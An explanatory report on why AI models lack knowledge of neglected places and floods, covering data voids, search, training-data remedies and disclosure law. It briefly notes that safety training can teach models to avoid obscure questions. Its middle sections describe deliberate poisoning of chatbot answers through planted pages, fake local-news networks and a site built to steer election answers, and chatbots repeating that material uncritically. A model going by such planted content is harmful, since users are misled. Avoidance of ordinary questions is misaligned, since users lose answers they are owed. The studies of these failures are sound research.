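A data void is a search topic on which little trustworthy material exists, so whoever publishes first fills it. Unlike a reporting gap, it exists only if people search for the topic. The Toreki flood is a reporting gap whether or not anyone asks about it, and it becomes a data void once people search for it and find almost nothing reliable.

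Golebiewski and boyd described five ways data voids arise, and Guerra and colleagues apply their list to chatbots. The one closest to journalism is breaking news. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people searched for the town's name before officials had released any information, and found false claims that left-wing groups were responsible. Voids also form around newly invented terms, around old terms that reliable writers have stopped using, and around loaded questions that reputable sources don't address. In the fifth kind, two phrases for the same subject lead to separate sets of pages, as in 2018, when searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different material.

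A void around breaking news usually closes within hours or days, as reporters' articles push the early claims down the search rankings. A void can stay open indefinitely in a place that reporters never visit. The last kind of void could also affect neglected places, since a government and the residents may use different names for the same district.

Guerra and colleagues tested how chatbots behave in such voids. They published one page on each of 56 subjects with little reliable text about them, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those subjects. Content from the page appeared in 31 percent of the answers, or 42.3 percent when the page was on a site that search engines had already indexed. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8 percent of the content they used or cited, so about 22 percent of all answers repeated the planted material without caution.

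Asking in a sceptical tone or using a different chatbot made little difference. The study was large enough to rule out big effects, such as a halving of the odds, but not small ones. It also assumed that the user already had a reason to ask about the subject in the planted page's own terms. Ordinary questions in different words would probably have led to the page less often.

A search engine shows a sparse or odd list of results, which may make a user suspicious. A chatbot turns the same results into a fluent paragraph with a few citations, so a claim from a single page can look like an established fact.

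The result is also encouraging for places like Toreki. A model learns very little from a single document in pretraining, but one indexed page reached four answers in ten, and an accurate page should be able to do the same. A few clear paragraphs about the flood from a local volunteer, with the district's name, the date and the toll, might help chatbot users more than the agency's table has. However, the planted pages closely matched the researchers' questions, and a volunteer wouldn't know in advance how people will phrase their own.

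### Websites that pose as local newspapers

People who want to mislead chatbots can also imitate the kind of source that is missing. In June 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from a network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created the network, which regularly spread stories that served Russian interests. The chatbots repeated the false stories in a third of their responses, even though the *New York Times* had published a front-page article about Dougan the month before.

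A fake local paper is hard to spot because few people outside a city know what its real papers are called. The loss of real papers probably makes faking one easier, since a fake with a plausible name has no competitor in the search results if the town has no newspaper. Lawfare describes state-backed outlets that also imitate legitimate media and write for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

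Later audits found that the problem worsened for a time. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda lookalikes.

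NewsGuard chooses false claims that are already circulating, so these percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary question gets a false answer. In a June 2025 audit of 11 models, NewsGuard (2025) reported a failure rate of 40 percent, but it counted refusals to answer as failures along with false claims. A chatbot that honestly replied that it could find nothing reliable would have lost marks, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised in other tests.

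According to that audit, chatbots failed during breaking news because reliable information was often scarce or late, and false claims spread widely before reporters had published anything the chatbots could find. Guerra and colleagues cite a similar finding by Alyukov and others, who attributed the Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids rather than the volume of propaganda. If this is right, more reporting on neglected subjects would help more than removing some of the propaganda.

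One person can now easily fill part of such a void. One man used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website about the 2026 US elections. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes it as a site designed to influence chatbots, and quotes *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of answers to questions about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profit organisations, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

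These figures measure how often chatbots relied on the site, not how often their answers were wrong. Claude's first answers show that better-established sources were available, at least for the races that the non-profit guides covered, but the chatbots often used a newer one. For county judge or school board races, there may have been no other guide.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with two NewsGuard researchers, who wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though NPR advised more caution about some of the AI summaries that appear above search results. The chatbots' results may reflect real improvement since 2025, but the two sets of questions differ.

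A list of a state's false claims is a fairly easy test of how chatbots handle data voids. By the time researchers can list a claim, somebody has investigated it, and a chatbot that searches the web can find the correction. But a false report that the wells in Toreki are safe to drink from would attract no fact-checkers, and the only pages about the wells might be false.

### When search does help

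Search can fill a gap only if somebody has put the information online, a search engine has indexed the page, the page ranks high enough for the model to see it, and the model reads it correctly. The register example from the previous section, whose figures are all invented, illustrates how quickly these conditions can reduce the number of gaps that search fills. Of 200 floods, 75 had no document in the training corpus, and a news archive had articles about 30 of those.

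| Condition | Floods left |
|---|---|
| Missing from the training corpus | 75 |
| Reported online | 30 |
| Page indexed by the search engine | 24 |
| Page among the results that the model reads | 15 |
| Answer gives the right flood and death toll | 12 |

In this example, search recovers 16 percent of the missing floods. Better ranking and more careful reading could double that, but search still couldn't find 45 of the floods until someone wrote about them. Some of those 45 might appear in aid agency reports or government records that a news archive doesn't contain, where a search could find them.

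The results would be far better for events that many outlets covered. If 500 pages describe the Halvern flood, it hardly matters that a search engine missed most of them or that the model read only five. Search is therefore most reliable for recent, widely reported events, which the training data lacks only because it is out of date. Search can also help with an obscure fact that is covered by one good page, such as a planning decision on a council's website, but the answer then depends on that page and on the wording of the question. A user can improve the odds by giving the date and any other spelling of the place's name, and by repeating the question in the local language.

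An unsuccessful search can also be informative. A model that answers from its weights can't easily tell a flood that never happened from one missing from its training data. After a search, it could state that it looked for reports from the district in two languages and found only articles about other places. That would not prove that nothing happened, since the search engine may not have indexed a relevant page, but it would give an aid worker a reason to phone someone in Toreki.

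Researchers could also use a register-based benchmark to measure what search adds, by asking each question once with search off and once with it on. For each flood the model missed both times, a person who knows the local languages would then look for any document about it, to find out whether the search had failed or there was nothing to find.

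## Can better training data close the gaps?

Better training data can close some of the gaps, mainly where the missing text already exists. Experiments show gains from rewriting discarded pages, restating rare facts in many ways, and training on a newspaper archive. Events that were never reported would first have to be written up, and nobody appears to have tested whether models then learn about them.

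| Gap | Remedy | Measured gain in a model's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus gap: a filter removed the text | Rewrite rejected pages, or filter less | Yes, on general knowledge |
| Learning gap: the model saw too little text | Restate the same facts in many ways | Yes, on facts from Wikipedia |
| Access gap: the text is offline, or in a language with little text online | Open archives, transcribe, translate | Yes, for one Swedish news archive |
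| Reporting gap: nobody wrote it down | Use registers, records and interviews, or pay reporters | None found |

### Rewriting what the filters discard

Filters can remove up to 99 percent of crawled text, and many of the rejected pages contain facts in poor prose. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a method called ReWire for recovering these pages. They started with pages that had passed simple rules, such as those on length and repetition, but had not yet gone through a quality classifier. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, identified each page's purpose and wrote an improved version. A classifier then kept the best tenth of the results. About 82 percent of the added documents came from pages that the usual filter would have discarded.

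The researchers pretrained models from scratch with and without the rewritten text. On a group of knowledge tests that includes trivia and exam questions, the rewritten text raised accuracy from 51.3 to 54.3 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 44.0 to 45.7 percent for one with 3 billion. On a wider set of 22 tests, the larger model improved more from adding rewritten pages than from doubling the crawled text.

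Some of the added knowledge came from the rewriting model, not the pages. One rejected page was spam that repeated the phrase "insert excel into onenote" among random words, and ReWire turned it into a tidy guide to putting spreadsheets into a note-taking program. This is harmless for popular software. But given a garbled notice about the Toreki flood, the rewriting model would have had only general information about floods to draw on, and might have added a plausible death toll for the next model to learn. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of invented content and suggest filtering the rewritten text for factual accuracy.

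Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained a small model to rewrite pages while keeping their meaning, structure and length. Its rewrites preserved 95 percent of the key points in a sample of 30,000 texts. These are the scores on world knowledge, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. RePro has two scores because the researchers tried two rewriting models.

| Size of the trained model | Filtered pages only | With ReWire | With RePro |
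|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 28.7 | 31.2 | 29.8 and 30.3 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 36.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 and 37.8 |

RePro preserved far more of the original content than ReWire but did no better on knowledge tests. ReWire may have had an advantage because its text came from a larger pool of pages. The tests also cover widely documented facts, which a rewriting model can supply from its own memory, so they don't measure whether obscure details, such as the name of a village, survived the rewriting.

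Developers also have little reason to choose neglected pages for rewriting. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that when good text is scarce, rewriting high-quality pages works better than rewriting low-quality ones, even though it repeats knowledge the corpus already has. Rewritten text can't replace ordinary web pages. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), training on rewritten text improved models' general knowledge but led to lower scores on commonsense tests than training on web text.

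### Removing the filters

Another option is to stop filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a raw sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with the output of five filters. One filter, which keeps only pages containing at least two common English words such as "the" and "of", removed about half the text. The strictest kept 2.1 percent. Among models that had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, those trained on the raw sample predicted new text better than those trained on any filtered version.

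Removing the common-word filter would at least help to keep the relief agency's table on Toreki in the corpus. But the experiment measured how well models predict cleaned web text, not whether they remember rare facts, and a model would still see the table only once. The approach also needs enormous computing power. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might start to win at about 10³⁰ operations. Training takes roughly

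operations = 6 × parameters × tokens read

so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations to read the crawl once, around 700 times less than the estimate.

### Restating rare facts

Rewriting page by page tends to lose the kind of detail that matters for Toreki. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, found that two established rewriting methods kept 73 percent and 77 percent of the facts in Wikipedia articles. The methods often dropped people and places mentioned in passing, along with entries in lists and tables. They also tended to reduce exact dates to years.

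AFCS works from individual facts instead of whole pages. A language model extracts each fact from an article, using separate instructions for prose, tables, lists and numbers, and then checks it against the source. For each fact it keeps, the model writes several texts, such as a summary, a paraphrase, or a question with its answer. This raised the share of facts that survived to 85 percent. With separate instructions for tables and lists, the model recovered 82.4 percent of the facts in them, compared with 48.7 percent for a simpler extractor.

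Wang and colleagues then continued pretraining an open 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. These are its scores on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and things, grouped by the subject's monthly views. WRAP is one of the two established rewriting methods.

| Monthly views | Before | After WRAP | After AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
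| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.9% |

Models improved on less popular subjects but not on the most popular ones. Repetition and breadth both helped. When the researchers held the amount of training constant, models did worse if they saw only one question per fact, and worse still if the text covered only half of the facts. However, the method inherits Wikipedia's bias towards some regions and can't teach a model about a district that has no article.

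Restating facts works best on a small collection of documents. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline or writing a quiz, and then use them to write training text. They tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on obscure questions whose answers were in a set of Wikipedia articles.

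| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers about the articles | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No extra training, but the right article with each question | 65.9% |

Repeating the articles word for word doubled accuracy, but varied restatements raised it far more. There were about 6,000 articles, or 0.1 percent of Wikipedia, and each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words, more than 600,000 per article. Supplying the right article with each question worked just as well as the varied restatements, so for a small collection a good search tool takes much less effort.

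Recall fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many articles. They largely solved this by letting the model change faster during training and mixing in more ordinary web text. They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. Developers can therefore help a model remember rare facts without making it larger. They can choose which facts to repeat, and they could choose facts about places that the press neglects.

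### When new facts damage old ones

Adding facts can also make a model less reliable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts the models could already answer questions about correctly and 8,000 they couldn't. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had previously gotten right fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training included no new facts.

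The damage came mostly from names that resemble one another. After learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, a model gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random codes in place of names, even a million new facts did almost no harm. Adding thousands of neglected villages to a model could cause similar damage, since their names often resemble those of better-known places nearby.

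Kaplan and colleagues also found a fix, called self-distillation. They keep a frozen copy of the model from early in the fine-tuning and penalise the model for moving away from its predictions:

total error = error on the new examples + λ × difference from the frozen copy's predictions

The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The penalty cut the loss of old knowledge to about 2 points, while the model learned the new facts almost as well. The main results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but models with 7 and 8 billion showed the same pattern.

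Other studies support the warning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises research in which false answers increased with the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data. A little fine-tuning may not even teach the new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered up to 80 percent of the questions that resembled its training data, but none about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. Fine-tuning to reduce geographical erasure also taught the model no new facts.

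Later stages can also hide a rare fact that the model has learned. According to Badhe and colleagues, training that rewards safe, helpful answers can teach a model to avoid obscure questions, and common methods of generating text discard improbable words, which sometimes include the right name.

### Other languages and other places

The clearest evidence that journalism improves a model's local knowledge comes from Sweden. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) collected 21.7 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, including its local papers, and kept 14.6 million after cleaning and removing duplicates. They then continued pretraining Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on these articles. The model's score on a test of facts about Sweden, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, rose from 20.6 to between 41 and 42. One of the researchers works for Bonnier,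 which could benefit from a model built on its archive.

A smaller model trained only on the articles did worse than before on a set of editorial tasks, and improved when the researchers mixed in code, English text and general Swedish text. Some of the gain in knowledge may therefore come from sources such as Swedish Wikipedia. The larger model's score on a Swedish version of a general knowledge exam fell from 58.1 to 53.3 with a training method that limits changes to the weights, and to 30.6 without that limit.

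Most neglected languages have no comparable archive. The Swedish researchers had roughly 350 times as many articles in Swedish as the ten-year Common Crawl news collection has in Yoruba. Adapting a model to a language is not enough either, since the Nigerian model N-ATLaS still scored poorly.

The same problem appears within a rich country. *CARTE* (2026), a test of what models know about France, found that models from three families know more about the capital region and national matters than about other regions. French-specific models had no systematic advantage over multilingual models of the same size on regional vocabulary. *CARTE* suggests that regional French is as scarce in French-centred corpora as in multilingual ones.

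Translating local reporting into a language the model handles well can probably help. Translating Nigerian radio bulletins and newspapers into English would add facts about Nigeria, but none of these studies measured the effect. Translating British text into Yoruba would improve fluency without adding much about Nigeria.

Sometimes a model's training data contains the local fact, but the model gives another country's answer. Asked when the school year starts, a model tends to answer September, which is wrong in Australia. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained models on news articles that began with the web address, country and continent of their source. They asked each question for two countries with different answers, stating the country each time. The larger model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1 percent of pairs if it had trained with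 the labels, and in 21.4 percent if it hadn't. Labels make better use of existing coverage, but they don't supply local facts missing from the corpus.

### From speech and records to text

Several newsrooms are trying to make spoken languages usable by AI systems. Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries’ languages alive* describes how El Surti, an outlet in Paraguay, is building a dataset of spoken Guaraní, a language with almost 12 million speakers. Its contributors use Common Voice, a Mozilla platform that collects recordings for speech technology. In Nigeria, The Republic is training a speech model on Hausa, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili. Tama Media, a West African outlet, is testing an app that uses a database of news sources to answer spoken questions, and it plans to add languages such as Wolof and Bambara.

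These projects mainly help people ask questions and hear answers in their own language. The article reports no measured change in what any model knows. Good speech recognition could still fill an access gap by turning years of village radio into text. It would also make it cheaper to transcribe interviews with people who remember events that nobody recorded.

Written records are easier to process. American court opinions are already in the Pile corpus, and political scientists have built LocalView, a database of transcripts from videos of local government meetings. Event registers are also promising, since a program like AFCS could turn each row into sentences. Writing 200 versions of each event in a register of 25,000, at 150 tokens per version, would produce 750 million tokens, or 0.005 percent of a corpus the size of FineWeb. No published study appears to have tried this with an event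 register and then tested a model trained on the text.

If an event left no record, someone has to go and ask about it. In Britain, the BBC funds about 165 local democracy reporters to do this kind of work. They cover councils and share their stories with other news outlets, which also gives a crawler more than one chance to find each story. However, nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots know more about the councils that these reporters cover.

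Reporting is cheap by the standards of AI development. Nguyen and colleagues generated about 400 billion tokens, using about 88,000 hours on powerful chips for every 100 billion. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $700,000, enough to pay about a dozen reporters $60,000 each for a year. Their articles would be a tiny addition to a training corpus, so a model might learn little from them unless the developer also added restated versions. A model with search could use the articles immediately.

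### Objections to filling the gaps

Adding text to a training corpus means choosing what to include. A register leaves out small events, a newspaper archive reflects decades of decisions by its editors, and a developer that pays to have facts restated must decide which ones to include. This problem applies equally to the corpora developers already use, but developers who choose text deliberately can publish their criteria. For example, a developer could restate a random sample of register entries instead of the most famous ones, though the sample would still lack any events missing from the register.

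Official records carry the state's view, and in some countries few other records exist. Daria Minsky, a Belarusian media specialist whom the Reuters Institute interviewed, found that DeepSeek used "Belorussian", a spelling she associates with the regime, while ChatGPT used "Belarusian". Adding government archives from such a country could fill gaps in dates and places but increase the slant toward the state's view. Waight and colleagues' experiment showed that a small number of scripted articles can change a model's answers. Labels like those in *MAPLE* might help a model attribute a claim to its source, but that study tested labels for place, not political control. Developers could also pair official records with independent ones to increase the number of documents that support the less common account.

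Text that helps a model can also harm the people it describes. A detailed report on sexual abuse in a small village may identify a victim even without a name, and a list of displaced families could help the militia that drove them out. *Rewriting History* showed in retraining experiments that developers can't reliably remove such information once a model has learned it. Most of what an aid worker needs is less sensitive. The date, district, death toll and state of the roads would fill much of the Toreki gap without exposing anyone, and more sensitive material could stay in a searchable archive with controlled access.

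Some communities don't want to be included in training data on a company's terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, used recordings from its community to build speech recognition for the Māori language, but has declined to hand the data to large technology companies. It shares data under a licence meant to ensure that Māori people benefit. Open platforms instead release recordings without conditions, so anyone can use them, including companies that give nothing back. Borggren and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which publishers adapt a model themselves and keep control of it. That requires money and skills that a village radio station is unlikely to have.

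A community that refuses to share its stories as training data will remain poorly represented, and its members may get worse answers as a result. They may still prefer that to losing control of their stories. A developer can respect the choice and train the model to respond that it lacks information about the community instead of guessing.

### What developers must disclose

Outsiders can check whether any of this has happened only if developers describe their data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of new general-purpose models. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks for the types of data, their size in broad ranges, the latest date of collection and the main languages. It also asks developers to name large public datasets and to list the 10 percent of scraped web domains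 that supplied the most content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a high-level description of the datasets, including their sources and collection dates.

The collection date shows which events are too recent for the model to have learned about, but the other information reveals little about omissions. If a developer scraped all 133,565 sites in Common Crawl's ten-year news archive, its list would name about 13,400 of them. A small newspaper in rural Nigeria would probably be missing from the list whether or not the crawler had reached it. If the newspaper did appear, readers still wouldn't know whether its reports had survived the filters. The template has developers state whether they have agreements with rights holders, but they don't have to name the publishers.

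A summary could therefore show that a corpus has very little Hausa, but not that it has nothing about a particular district or flood. Regulators could ask for counts of the documents left after filtering, by country and language, like those Al Ghussin and colleagues calculated for FineWeb. They could also ask for a search tool that counts the documents that match a phrase. Developers may object that this would reveal trade secrets. They could instead run the register check themselves and publish only the share of events in each region that have no document in the corpus, without disclosing where the text came from.
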